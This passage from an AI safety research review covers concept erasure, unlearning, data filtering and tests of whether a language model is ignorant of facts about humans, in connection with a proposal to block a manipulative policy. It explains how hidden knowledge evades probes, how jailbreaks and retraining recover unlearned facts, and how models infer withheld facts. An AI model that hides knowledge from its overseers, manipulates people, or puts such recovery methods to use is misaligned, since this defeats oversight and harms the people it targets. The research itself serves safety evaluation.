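The average representation is (0, 0) for both women and men, so LEACE would change nothing. No linear predictor can get its cross-entropy below 1 bit. But the product r₁ × r₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a predictor that can multiply the two numbers recovers the whole bit. Hobson's XOR trick has the same structure, since each of its two digits is a fair coin toss on its own but together they determine the secret.

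Even a linear score can leak information here. The rule "woman if r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1, otherwise man" is right for three of the four kinds of message, and its answers reveal about 0.311 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and counting mistakes is not a convex loss.

### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Some earlier work had assumed that if linear predictors cannot recover a secret from a representation, a linear classifier that uses the representation for something else cannot reveal it either. Ravfogel and colleagues found a flaw in this argument. A classifier with several outputs calculates a linear score for each one and then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step.

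In the example, three outputs are enough for the classifier's choice to reveal the writer's gender every time. Their scores can be r₁ + r₂, −(r₁ + r₂) and the constant 1. The first score is highest for the message (1, 1), the second for (−1, −1), and the constant for both kinds of message from men. Ravfogel and colleagues use four outputs, one for each quadrant. They also prove more generally that if flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group, a classifier with enough outputs can reveal the group almost perfectly.

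They also prove that a classifier with two outputs cannot leak more than the tolerance ε if the representation meets a stricter kind of guardedness, against predictors whose probabilities take only two values, δ and 1 − δ. The output of such a predictor depends only on which side of a straight line the representation falls. The rule that was right three times out of four is a predictor of this kind, so the four messages do not meet the stricter condition, and a two-output classifier can leak up to 0.311 bits from them.

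If the tolerance is zero and the groups are equally large, the stricter condition means that no straight cut does better than chance. A theorem by Cramér and Wold then implies that both groups have the same distribution, so no predictor of any kind can tell them apart. With a small tolerance, the groups can still be perfectly distinguishable. Imagine a 10-by-10 chequerboard of equally common messages, with women on the black squares and men on the white ones. No straight cut is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Yet every diagonal has a single colour, so a classifier with 19 outputs, one per diagonal, recovers the gender perfectly.

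Ravfogel and colleagues found such leaks in real data too. They used *Bias in Bios*, a set of short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession, and erased gender from BERT's representations until linear classifiers did at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then searched for the classifiers that would reveal the most about gender, and those with four to eight outputs recovered almost all the information. The researchers built these classifiers to leak, so an ordinary classifier of professions might reveal much less. But the last layer of a language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each possible next word, which is far more than such a leak requires.

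### Nonlinear erasure

To protect a secret from every predictor, a method must give the groups the same distribution of representations, and equal averages are only one part of that. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursue this with a method called LEOPARD. It measures the similarity of two representations with a kernel,

k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′|² / 2σ²)

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. If the groups have the same distribution, two random women are as similar on average as a random woman and a random man.

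In the four-message example, with σ² = 2, the average similarity is 0.568 for two draws of the same gender and 0.368 for two draws of different genders. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is twice the difference between these values, or about 0.40. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it detects differences between distributions even when their averages are equal.

LEOPARD searches for a projection, a linear map that discards some dimensions, with the lowest discrepancy. On *Bias in Bios*, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy before erasure and 54.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 53.5 per cent for guessing. To achieve this, LEOPARD kept only 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lost considerable useful information. On tweets labelled by dialect, classifiers still reached about 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.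 These results cover only the classifiers that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained, and they call nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem".

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe the task as another game. The adversary chooses a function f of the representation and a function g of the secret so that the two vary together as strongly as possible. The encoder tries to leave it no such pair:

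min over encoders, max over f and g of Cov(f(R), g(S))

In the four-message example, f could be the product r₁ × r₂. Akbari and colleagues replace the search for f and g with a single measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which covers an unlimited range of smooth functions. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the secret are independent.

Some earlier kernel methods mapped representations into a richer space and erased the secret linearly there. Akbari and colleagues explain that this stops only predictors that are linear in that space, much as LEACE stops only those that are linear in the original space. They tested erased representations with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the accuracy of the most successful one. The best earlier methods left that accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator,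 which alternates over many rounds between training an encoder and rearranging its output, brought it close to chance.

The theoretical guarantee covers every predictor, but only if the true HSIC is zero. Developers can only estimate HSIC from a finite sample, and they have to assume that any dependence is reasonably smooth. Suppose the representation consists of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and the writer is a woman exactly when their product is 1. With the same kernel, the squared discrepancy between women and men falls from 0.40 to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. No realistic sample could distinguish this from zero, but multiplying the 50 numbers always reveals whether the writer is a woman. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce such a code, but a near-zero estimate can't rule it out.

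Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a decoder, which receives both the erased representation and the secret and has to rebuild the original. Because the decoder gets the secret separately, the encoder has no need to include it. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(R, S)

Their main theorem concerns the ideal case. If the decoder rebuilds every original X perfectly and R is exactly independent of S, then R guards the secret against every predictor and also keeps as much other information as possible:

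I(X;R) = H(X|S)

The theorem assumes the independence that protects the secret and proves that the representation loses nothing else. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on limited data may not reach this ideal, so they too rely on classifiers trained after the erasure to test it. At the settings they highlight for *Bias in Bios*, these classifiers predicted gender with about 56 per cent accuracy from BERT's representations and about 63 per cent from those of a newer model, Llama.

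The theorem also assumes that the rest of the original is independent of the secret. In real biographies, a person's profession is evidence about their gender, just as the dog's name in Hobson's example is evidence about the password. An encoder that keeps all such evidence cannot hide the secret completely. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that a slight dependence between the secret and the rest made erasure only slightly worse.

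## Can ignorance of facts about humans be defined and tested?

General facts about people, unlike a writer's gender, are the same in every training example. Comments under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* identified the problem this causes. A reader recommended Hobson's secret-keeping AI, and the reply described such designs as a game against an adversary, which works only if the adversary does not already know the secret. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the adversary got it from the model.

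Developers can test whether a training method leaves a password in a model's parameters because they can vary the password. They toss a coin to choose "maple" or "cedar", put the chosen word in the training data, and train a model. They do this 20 times, with a new toss each time. An adversary studies ten of the models and their passwords, then tries to guess the other ten passwords from the remaining models' parameters. If the method leaves no trace, the adversary has only one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. Developers can't run this test for facts about humans, because they would have to repeat the training in worlds where humans are different.

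### A secret with only one value

The comments don't set out the mathematics, but it is short. If a secret S has only one possible value, that value has probability 1, and

H(S) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the secret S. If an onlooker is already certain of S, that entropy is zero, so I(S;A) is zero for every action A. The AI could write a complete psychology textbook from memory and still count as perfectly ignorant by this definition, because the onlooker would learn nothing about S from it. Requiring zero mutual information would therefore allow every policy, including one that exploits every known human weakness.

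Usable information, which counts only what a given class of predictors can extract, has the same problem. The class includes predictors that always give the same answer, and one of those is always right, so a predictor that uses the model's internal states cannot do better.

An adversary's accuracy at stating a fixed fact doesn't show whether a model knows it, because the adversary can learn the fact without looking at the model. A developer who relied on this test would conclude that every model knows the fact, even one with random parameters.

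Asking many different questions about people doesn't help, because each question has one fixed answer. For a randomly chosen question Q with answer Y, H(Y|Q) is therefore 0, even though Y itself has positive entropy because some answers are yes and others are no. An adversary that has memorised the answers needs no information from the model.

### A prior over possible humanities

The definition works again if S covers the ways humans could have been, which the prior over possible worlds in *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* allows. Suppose that people in half of these worlds care more about losing £10 than about gaining it, and that the reverse is true in the other half. An AI that writes the most persuasive advertisement for the people around it will stress losses in the first half and gains in the second, so its choice reveals 1 bit about their psychology, while writing the same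 advertisement in every world would reveal nothing.

However, the size of the leak depends on the prior. If the prior gives our actual psychology a probability of 99.9 per cent, S has an entropy of only 0.0114 bits. The manipulative AI can't leak more than that, so it would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.02 bits. Requiring the leak to be exactly zero would rule out this AI under either prior, but no measurement on a finite sample can establish that the requirement is met.

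Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a definition of this kind for facts stored in a model's parameters. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the parameters after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0

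If the answer had been 1949, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. Deeb and Roger apply this criterion only to questions whose answers nobody could realistically guess from general knowledge.

Developers could come close to checking this definition directly by changing 1948 to 1949 throughout the training data, correcting the dates of anniversaries to match, training a second model, and applying the same unlearning to both models. But edits like these couldn't produce the writings of a humanity that is indifferent to loss. Its insurance contracts, novels, casinos and criminal laws would all be different, and an editor would have to work out how such people live before rewriting the data. A developer can write down a prior over possible humanities and calculate with it, as in the advertising example, but can't obtain the training data that each would have produced.

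### The adversary's dilemma

As a substitute, the reply under Christiano's post considered training an adversary to answer questions about humans. Developers would have to stop the adversary from learning the facts itself. If they gave it little time or computing power, a model might know the facts but store them in a form the adversary could not read. The commenter was mostly put off the approach for other reasons, but was still interested in whether something like it could work.

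Researchers who study language models had already faced the problem of an adversary that learns too much when using probes, small networks that predict some property from a model's internal states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe has found the property in those states or has just learned the task. Their main example was predicting each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

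| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes were equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the largest could have scored nearly as well by memorising words. An adversary using a probe like that could also memorise answers about people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, still recommends comparing accuracy on real and random labels as a baseline. But this comparison doesn't measure only the probe's own ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one,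 so a trained model's states evidently make even meaningless labels easier to learn.

A weak adversary could miss facts that a model still stores. Suppose a model stores 1,000 yes-or-no facts about people as a string of bits, which it scrambles by XORing them with a random-looking sequence generated from a 40-bit key held elsewhere in its parameters. The model can unscramble each fact when it needs it, but an adversary that reads the string without the key finds only random-looking bits and is right half the time.

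A stronger adversary could try all 2⁴⁰ keys, about 1.1 trillion, and check each against facts it already knows. Sixty known facts would almost certainly be enough to identify the right key, because the chance that any wrong key fits all of them is about one in a million. The adversary could then read the other 940 facts. But an adversary with that much computing power and a good deal of knowledge about people might work out many of the 940 without the model, so its success would not prove that the model knew them.

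Ordinary training probably doesn't produce anything this elaborate, but knowledge does get hidden in simpler ways. One unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs a model's internal states when the input concerns a dangerous subject. Deeb and Roger point out that probes perform poorly on the resulting models, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge.

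### Splitting a set of facts

Deeb and Roger found a partial solution to the dilemma. They randomly split the facts that a model is supposed to have unlearned into two sets, T and V. An attacker retrains the model on T and then tests it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help in guessing V. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power then can't derive V from T, so if the retrained model answers questions about V correctly, the knowledge must already have been in its parameters. Developers can therefore make the attacker as strong as they like.

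In the cleanest version, the facts were randomly generated birth years for randomly generated names. To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

They also used real facts that the language model Llama 3 had learned in its original training, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After each of three unlearning methods, retraining on T brought the accuracy on V back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information without removing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, considers this kind of evaluation more rigorous than earlier ones.

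Retraining on T can undo a disguise that all the facts share, like the single key in the toy example. If every fact had its own key, retraining on T would not help recover the facts in V. Deeb and Roger tested an intermediate case by training a model to hide the birthdays of some invented people but not others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 per cent, and retraining raised this to 83 per cent. They still warn that the test could miss facts that a model hides separately, for example in different layers.

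### Which facts about people can pass through the test

The method suits personal details that vary from person to person, such as birthdays and addresses, because an adversary can train on some people and be tested on others. With real people, developers must allow for correlations between details. For example, a first name is evidence of someone's age, so an adversary may guess the age better than chance without any help from the model.

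Ignorance of differences between groups is harder to define and test, because two kinds of knowledge are involved. A test for erased gender checks whether a representation reveals that a particular message came from a woman. How women's messages differ from men's on average is a separate, general fact that is the same for every message. A model can pass the test and still encode that general fact. An encoder that removes signs of gender has to respond to the words that carry them, so its parameters must contain information about how women and men write.

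Developers could test for such general knowledge by treating the groups themselves as a sample. For example, they might train an adversary on how some occupations differ from the average and then test it on others. But there are few groups, and they have a lot in common. If the test has ten new groups with one yes-or-no question about each, an adversary that guesses at random has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right.

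General psychology is the hardest case and matters most for manipulation. Humanity is the only example of it, and its facts are closely connected. Someone who knows that people copy their neighbours and fear losing what they have can predict a lot about how people will respond to an advertisement. Retraining a model on T would therefore teach it much of V.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because skills are hard to divide into independent facts. They also had to filter a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge, because some tested skills or relied on the same information as others. Understanding people seems much more like coding than like a list of birthdays. Deeb and Roger mention manipulating humans among the dangers that unlearning should reduce, but they did not design any of their four datasets to measure it. A developer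 could pick out isolated facts from psychology, such as the percentage of volunteers who gave a certain answer in an experiment. The test would work on those facts, but a model could forget all of them and still be excellent at manipulating people.

Christiano's post also mentions hiding details of the training process, and some of these can be random. For example, a developer could randomly choose a tenth of the training answers for a second person to check, without changing any of those answers. The developer could then repeat a small training run with different random choices, just as with the password. Ordinary labellers' trust in camera footage can't be varied this way, because it is a fact about human psychology and has only one value.

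Some random details can't stay hidden. If a coin toss decides whether the raters prefer short or long answers, a successfully trained model will write answers of the preferred length, and anyone who reads them can infer the toss. A developer can therefore hide a detail completely only if it has no effect on what training rewards. Repeating a large training run is also expensive, so a developer would probably test small models and have to assume that a large one behaves the same way.

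### Invented people and invented populations

A developer who uses random personal details as the secret knows its entropy, but the birthday experiment suggests that how the model learns the details matters. The people were invented, so Deeb and Roger had to teach the model the birthdays in an extra round of training. Two of the three unlearning methods then looked fairly successful, though both had failed on facts from the original training. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while training it normally on other material, and the second method trains it on random wrong answers. After either method, retraining on T left accuracy on V below 35 per cent.

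Deeb and Roger suspect that a late round of training makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this type. A test that adds facts this late may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is. Developers could instead include the invented people in the original training data, but they would have to pay for a full training run.

Inventing whole populations would make both the definition and the test work again, though neither the comments nor Deeb and Roger discuss this more ambitious possibility. A simulation could have ten yes-or-no settings for how its inhabitants think, such as whether they fear losses and whether they copy one another. That makes 1,024 possible populations and gives the secret an entropy of 10 bits. Developers could train a separate AI in each population, let an adversary study 900 of these AIs, and ask it to infer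 the other 124 populations' settings from their AIs.

This would measure how well a training method keeps an AI ignorant of the people around it, but only for simulated people whose psychology has ten settings. Real people also reveal how they think through almost everything they make, and a simple simulation would contain few such traces. Developers could make the populations more realistic by having language models play the inhabitants. But those models learned from real humans, so every population would contain real human psychology, and the test could not detect anything the populations all shared.

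### Comparing how fast two adversaries learn

Developers could also accept that any adversary will eventually learn about people, and measure whether access to the model speeds this up. They would train two identical adversaries on the same questions but show only one of them the model's internal states. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a suitable quantity, although they were studying grammar and not secrets. For a learner that has seen a set d_N of N examples, the Bayesian mutual information between the internal states R and the secret S is

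I_θ(R → S | d_N) = H_θ(S | d_N) − H_θ(S | R, d_N)

The subscript θ marks the learner's own beliefs. Each H_θ is the learner's average cross-entropy loss, so it can be positive even if the truth has only one possible value. Suppose a learner assigns the right answer to a question about people a probability of 0.5 without the internal states and 0.8 with them. The gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.678 bits, although the ordinary mutual information is zero because the answer is fixed.

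This gives "what the model knows about humans" a workable meaning: how much a learner who does not yet know it could learn from the model. The dilemma returns when the learner improves. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under certain conditions, their measure approaches ordinary mutual information as N grows, or usable information if the truth lies outside the range of beliefs that the learner can hold. For a fact with one value, ordinary mutual information is zero. The adversary without access eventually does as well as the one with access, so the gap between them disappears even if the model contains all the information about people.

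The measure can also go wrong when the learner has too few examples. In one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, two variables are independent, but the learner starts out believing that they tend to match. If each has two equally likely values, the learner gives a match a probability of two-thirds and ends up with −0.085 bits of information, so it would have predicted better by ignoring the second variable. In their experiments, learners with very little data also did worse with BERT's internal states than without them. A developer who tested only with so little data might conclude that a model knew nothing.

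A baseline for these tests is also hard to find. Deeb and Roger criticise tests that count how many training steps a model needs to relearn a fact, because nobody knows how many steps would show that the fact was gone. Some methods also deliberately slow retraining. An adversary with access to the model can be compared with one without it, but this is unfair because a language model's states help a learner understand the questions even if they don't contain the answers. A fairer baseline would be an equally good language model that is certain to contain no facts about people, but a developer who could build one would have little need for the test.

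Control tasks might help. Developers could assign random answers to the same questions and test whether access to the model's states speeds up learning the true answers more than learning the random ones. But true answers follow patterns, so a model that doesn't know the answers but is good at finding patterns could produce the same result.

Even a fair comparison would give only an upper bound on the model's ignorance. In Christiano's illustrative figures, hiding facts about people works only if the model lacks more than 9,000 bits of information about how they answer questions. If an adversary that can read the model's internal states needs only 8,000 additional bits to describe how people answer, the model lacks at most about 8,000 bits, and the developers know that the plan has failed. If the adversary needs 20,000 bits, the developers still don't know whether the plan has worked, because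 a better adversary might need only 1,000.

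## Will a fact that is withheld or unlearned be inferred anyway?

Developers who can't prove that a model is ignorant of a subject can still measure how much training the model needs to become competent in it. By this measure, data filtering works far better than unlearning. But a filter removes the documents that state a fact, and a model may be able to infer the fact from the rest.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

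In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed biology text that might help somebody build a weapon. To find it, they compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the main stage of training, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8.4 per cent of the total. In a shorter final stage, they let some models train on the flagged documents that a small classifier had labelled harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

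O'Brien and colleagues measured success with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they showed the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it gave them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, though not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when the input concerns the unwanted subject. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered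 one.

When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the subject afterwards, the models substantially resisted throughout 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. Deeb and Roger had recovered hidden facts from their unlearned models by retraining them on other facts, but a filtered model has no hidden facts to recover.

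O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand, so the main obstacle would be finding suitable text. Creating the WMDP documents and exams cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. The models were also weak, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50 per cent on the original exam. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and in many cases raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

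### Filtering word by word

When an otherwise harmless document contains a dangerous sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or discard the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They point out that GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase, so short passages can teach a model a good deal.

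Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier judged each token in context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

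Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown. Let C be the computing power used to train a filtered model, and C₀ the computing power with which an unfiltered model would learn to predict medical text equally well. Then

slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. Training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in computing power corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with only 21 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend below the tested range. The exact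 figure is therefore less certain than the large gap between the two methods.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse on biology and no worse on more distant subjects. But they could still recognise medicine as a subject. A linear probe on their internal states distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model. After some training to refuse medical questions, the models with blank markers refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects.

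The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But it is measured relative to an unfiltered model, so it does not show how much the filtered model knows. Larger filtered models were still better at predicting medical text than smaller ones, though they improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models did. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Even in their small models, a slight increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective.

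### Steering knowledge into removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to limit the damage from such mistakes. Their method, selective gradient masking, lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines most of that knowledge to parameters that the developers can delete. In their main experiment, the subject was biology and the training data came from Wikipedia. The developers first reserve a small part of each layer. They then treat a passage in one of three ways:

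- If it is clearly about biology, training changes only the reserved parameters.
- If it clearly isn't, they set the reserved parameters to zero while the model processes it, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- If the label is uncertain, they train all the parameters as usual.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved parameters have begun to predict biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from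 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The Wikipedia experiment compared two filters on models with 254 million parameters. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain a lot of biology. Each model was then retrained until it predicted biology as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

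| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original data, or about 137 million tokens. Recovery after strict filtering or masking took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original data contained, so these models had to relearn most of the subject, whereas most of it was still easy to recover after RMU.

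Masking also removed more biology knowledge than either filter at the same level of performance on other subjects, although it needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing power than ordinary training. But its advantage over the weak filter in the retraining test was only 25 steps, and all these models are tiny by current standards.

### Working out a fact that no document states

A developer could delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave plenty of evidence for it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a language model can infer the fact from such evidence. The researchers gave five large cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on sentences stating the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers made the distances slightly inaccurate so that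 the model could not match them with memorised figures.

No single sentence identifies the city. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually leaves two possible points, and a distance from a third decides between them. The model saw 5,045 examples for each city. The researchers then asked it to name City 50337 without showing it any of the distances, and it was right 56 per cent of the time. It could also use the answer to choose a typical food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, giving the correct one an average probability of 57 per cent.

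The model answered without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. The model therefore seems to have worked out the locations during training, where nobody could have read its reasoning.

Four other tasks used the same design. In one, the model was trained on individual coin tosses and had to say how biased the coin was. Distinguishing a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the model had to combine many examples. The trained models often gave the wrong bias, but the probabilities they assigned to each answer revealed the correct coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained only on inputs and outputs of simple functions and could often write down the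 rule, such as "add 14". In a third, it was trained on whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even, and it assigned the correct hidden values an average probability of 80 per cent.

GPT-3.5's inferences became unreliable when the hidden fact was more complicated. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It also did poorly when each example came from one of two unnamed functions and it had to identify both, although it still beat the baseline. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. They had also made the task easier by training only on relevant clues, whereas real clues are scattered among billions of unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and both models are now several generations old.

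### Facts that survive unlearning

Unlearning often leaves the clues in place because it usually targets facts one at a time. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it still knows that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, the forgotten fact follows. They therefore count a fact e as unlearned only if

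f(G, e) ≤ γ

where G is everything the model still believes, f measures how strongly those beliefs support e, and γ is a tolerance. Like Hobson's secret-keeping assistant, which must also act as if it didn't know the dog's name, this definition covers evidence for the secret as well as the secret.

Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so Wei and colleagues ask it about facts related to the one it was meant to forget, and keep those it affirms with enough confidence. They then use a stronger language model to judge whether the target fact follows from them. They found that the usual tests overestimate forgetting, and that even related facts the model affirms with little confidence can undermine it. Their method shows what someone else could infer from the model's answers, but the unlearned model might be unable to make the same inference itself.

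Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, counted the routes by which a model could infer a forgotten fact from others it still knows. In their example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from knowing that Arthur is the father of both. For two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, they selected the 100 facts about relationships in the Harry Potter books that had the most support in what each model knew. They found 3,197 routes for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma, or about 32 and 28 per fact.

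A route's strength is defined as the model's confidence in its weakest fact. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in "Arthur is Ron's father" and 0.6 in "Arthur is Ginny's father". The route through Arthur then has a strength of 0.6. If unlearning reduces the strength to 0.15, the route's score is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. A route scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The table gives average scores for five unlearning methods.

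| What the researchers unlearned | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target facts | 0.56–0.84 | 0.11–0.57 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.88–0.94 | 0.49–0.70 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.94–0.97 | 0.21–1.00 |

The middle row uses a minimum cut, which breaks every route by removing the set of facts with the lowest total weight. Wang and colleagues use a fact's confidence as its weight. Suppose there is a second route through the children's mother, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. The four facts on the two routes have a total weight of 3.0, but removing just the weaker fact on each route, for a total of 1.3, breaks both. Gemma's perfect scores in the bottom row are misleading, because two of the methods reduced its scores on neighbouring facts and on reasoning to zero.

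Even unlearning only the targets weakened many of Qwen's supporting facts, partly because the training changed all the parameters. When the researchers trained a small add-on instead, the target-only scores fell to between −0.64 and 0.11, where a negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts. Longer lists of targets were harder to unlearn, even with the minimum cut. Qwen's average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The scores measure how well the supporting facts survive, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models used those facts to work out the targets again.

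Well-connected facts may be more or less likely than others to survive unlearning, depending on the method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the names in them were connected to the most prominent people in each domain. They tested four models with between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered the more connected questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to give generic replies, reduced these correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another, which directly makes the unwanted answers less probable, turned them negative, to between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other targets, so the second method damages them repeatedly.

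An experiment tested whether connections cause the difference by rewriting questions to mention more names without changing their meaning. With the rewritten questions, the share of correct answers rose from 11 to 69 per cent after the first unlearning method and fell from 13 to 4 per cent after the second. Extra names also give a model clues, which may explain part of the rise, but clues alone can't explain the fall.

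### Why filtering holds and unlearning leaks

The amount each method removes can explain why the results differ. O'Brien and colleagues discarded 8.4 per cent of their main training documents to hide one subject, and the strict Wikipedia filter removed three neighbouring subjects along with biology. Such filters remove most of the evidence a model could use to infer a missing fact. By contrast, Wang and colleagues removed 100 facts about a fictional world but left the models' other knowledge of it in place, and the cities experiment supplied thousands of clues. A filter that deleted the name of a virus but kept everything else about it would probably also let a model infer the name.

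A fact can still be inferred if even one route to it survives, so facts with more routes are harder to remove. Suppose a developer has a 93 per cent chance of breaking each route, independently of the others. A fact with one route then has a 7 per cent chance of remaining recoverable, while a fact with 30 routes has an 89 per cent chance. Even if the chance of breaking each route rises to 99 per cent, the fact with 30 routes remains recoverable 26 per cent of the time. Real routes share many of their facts, so they tend to break together, and the true chances for a fact with many routes would be lower.

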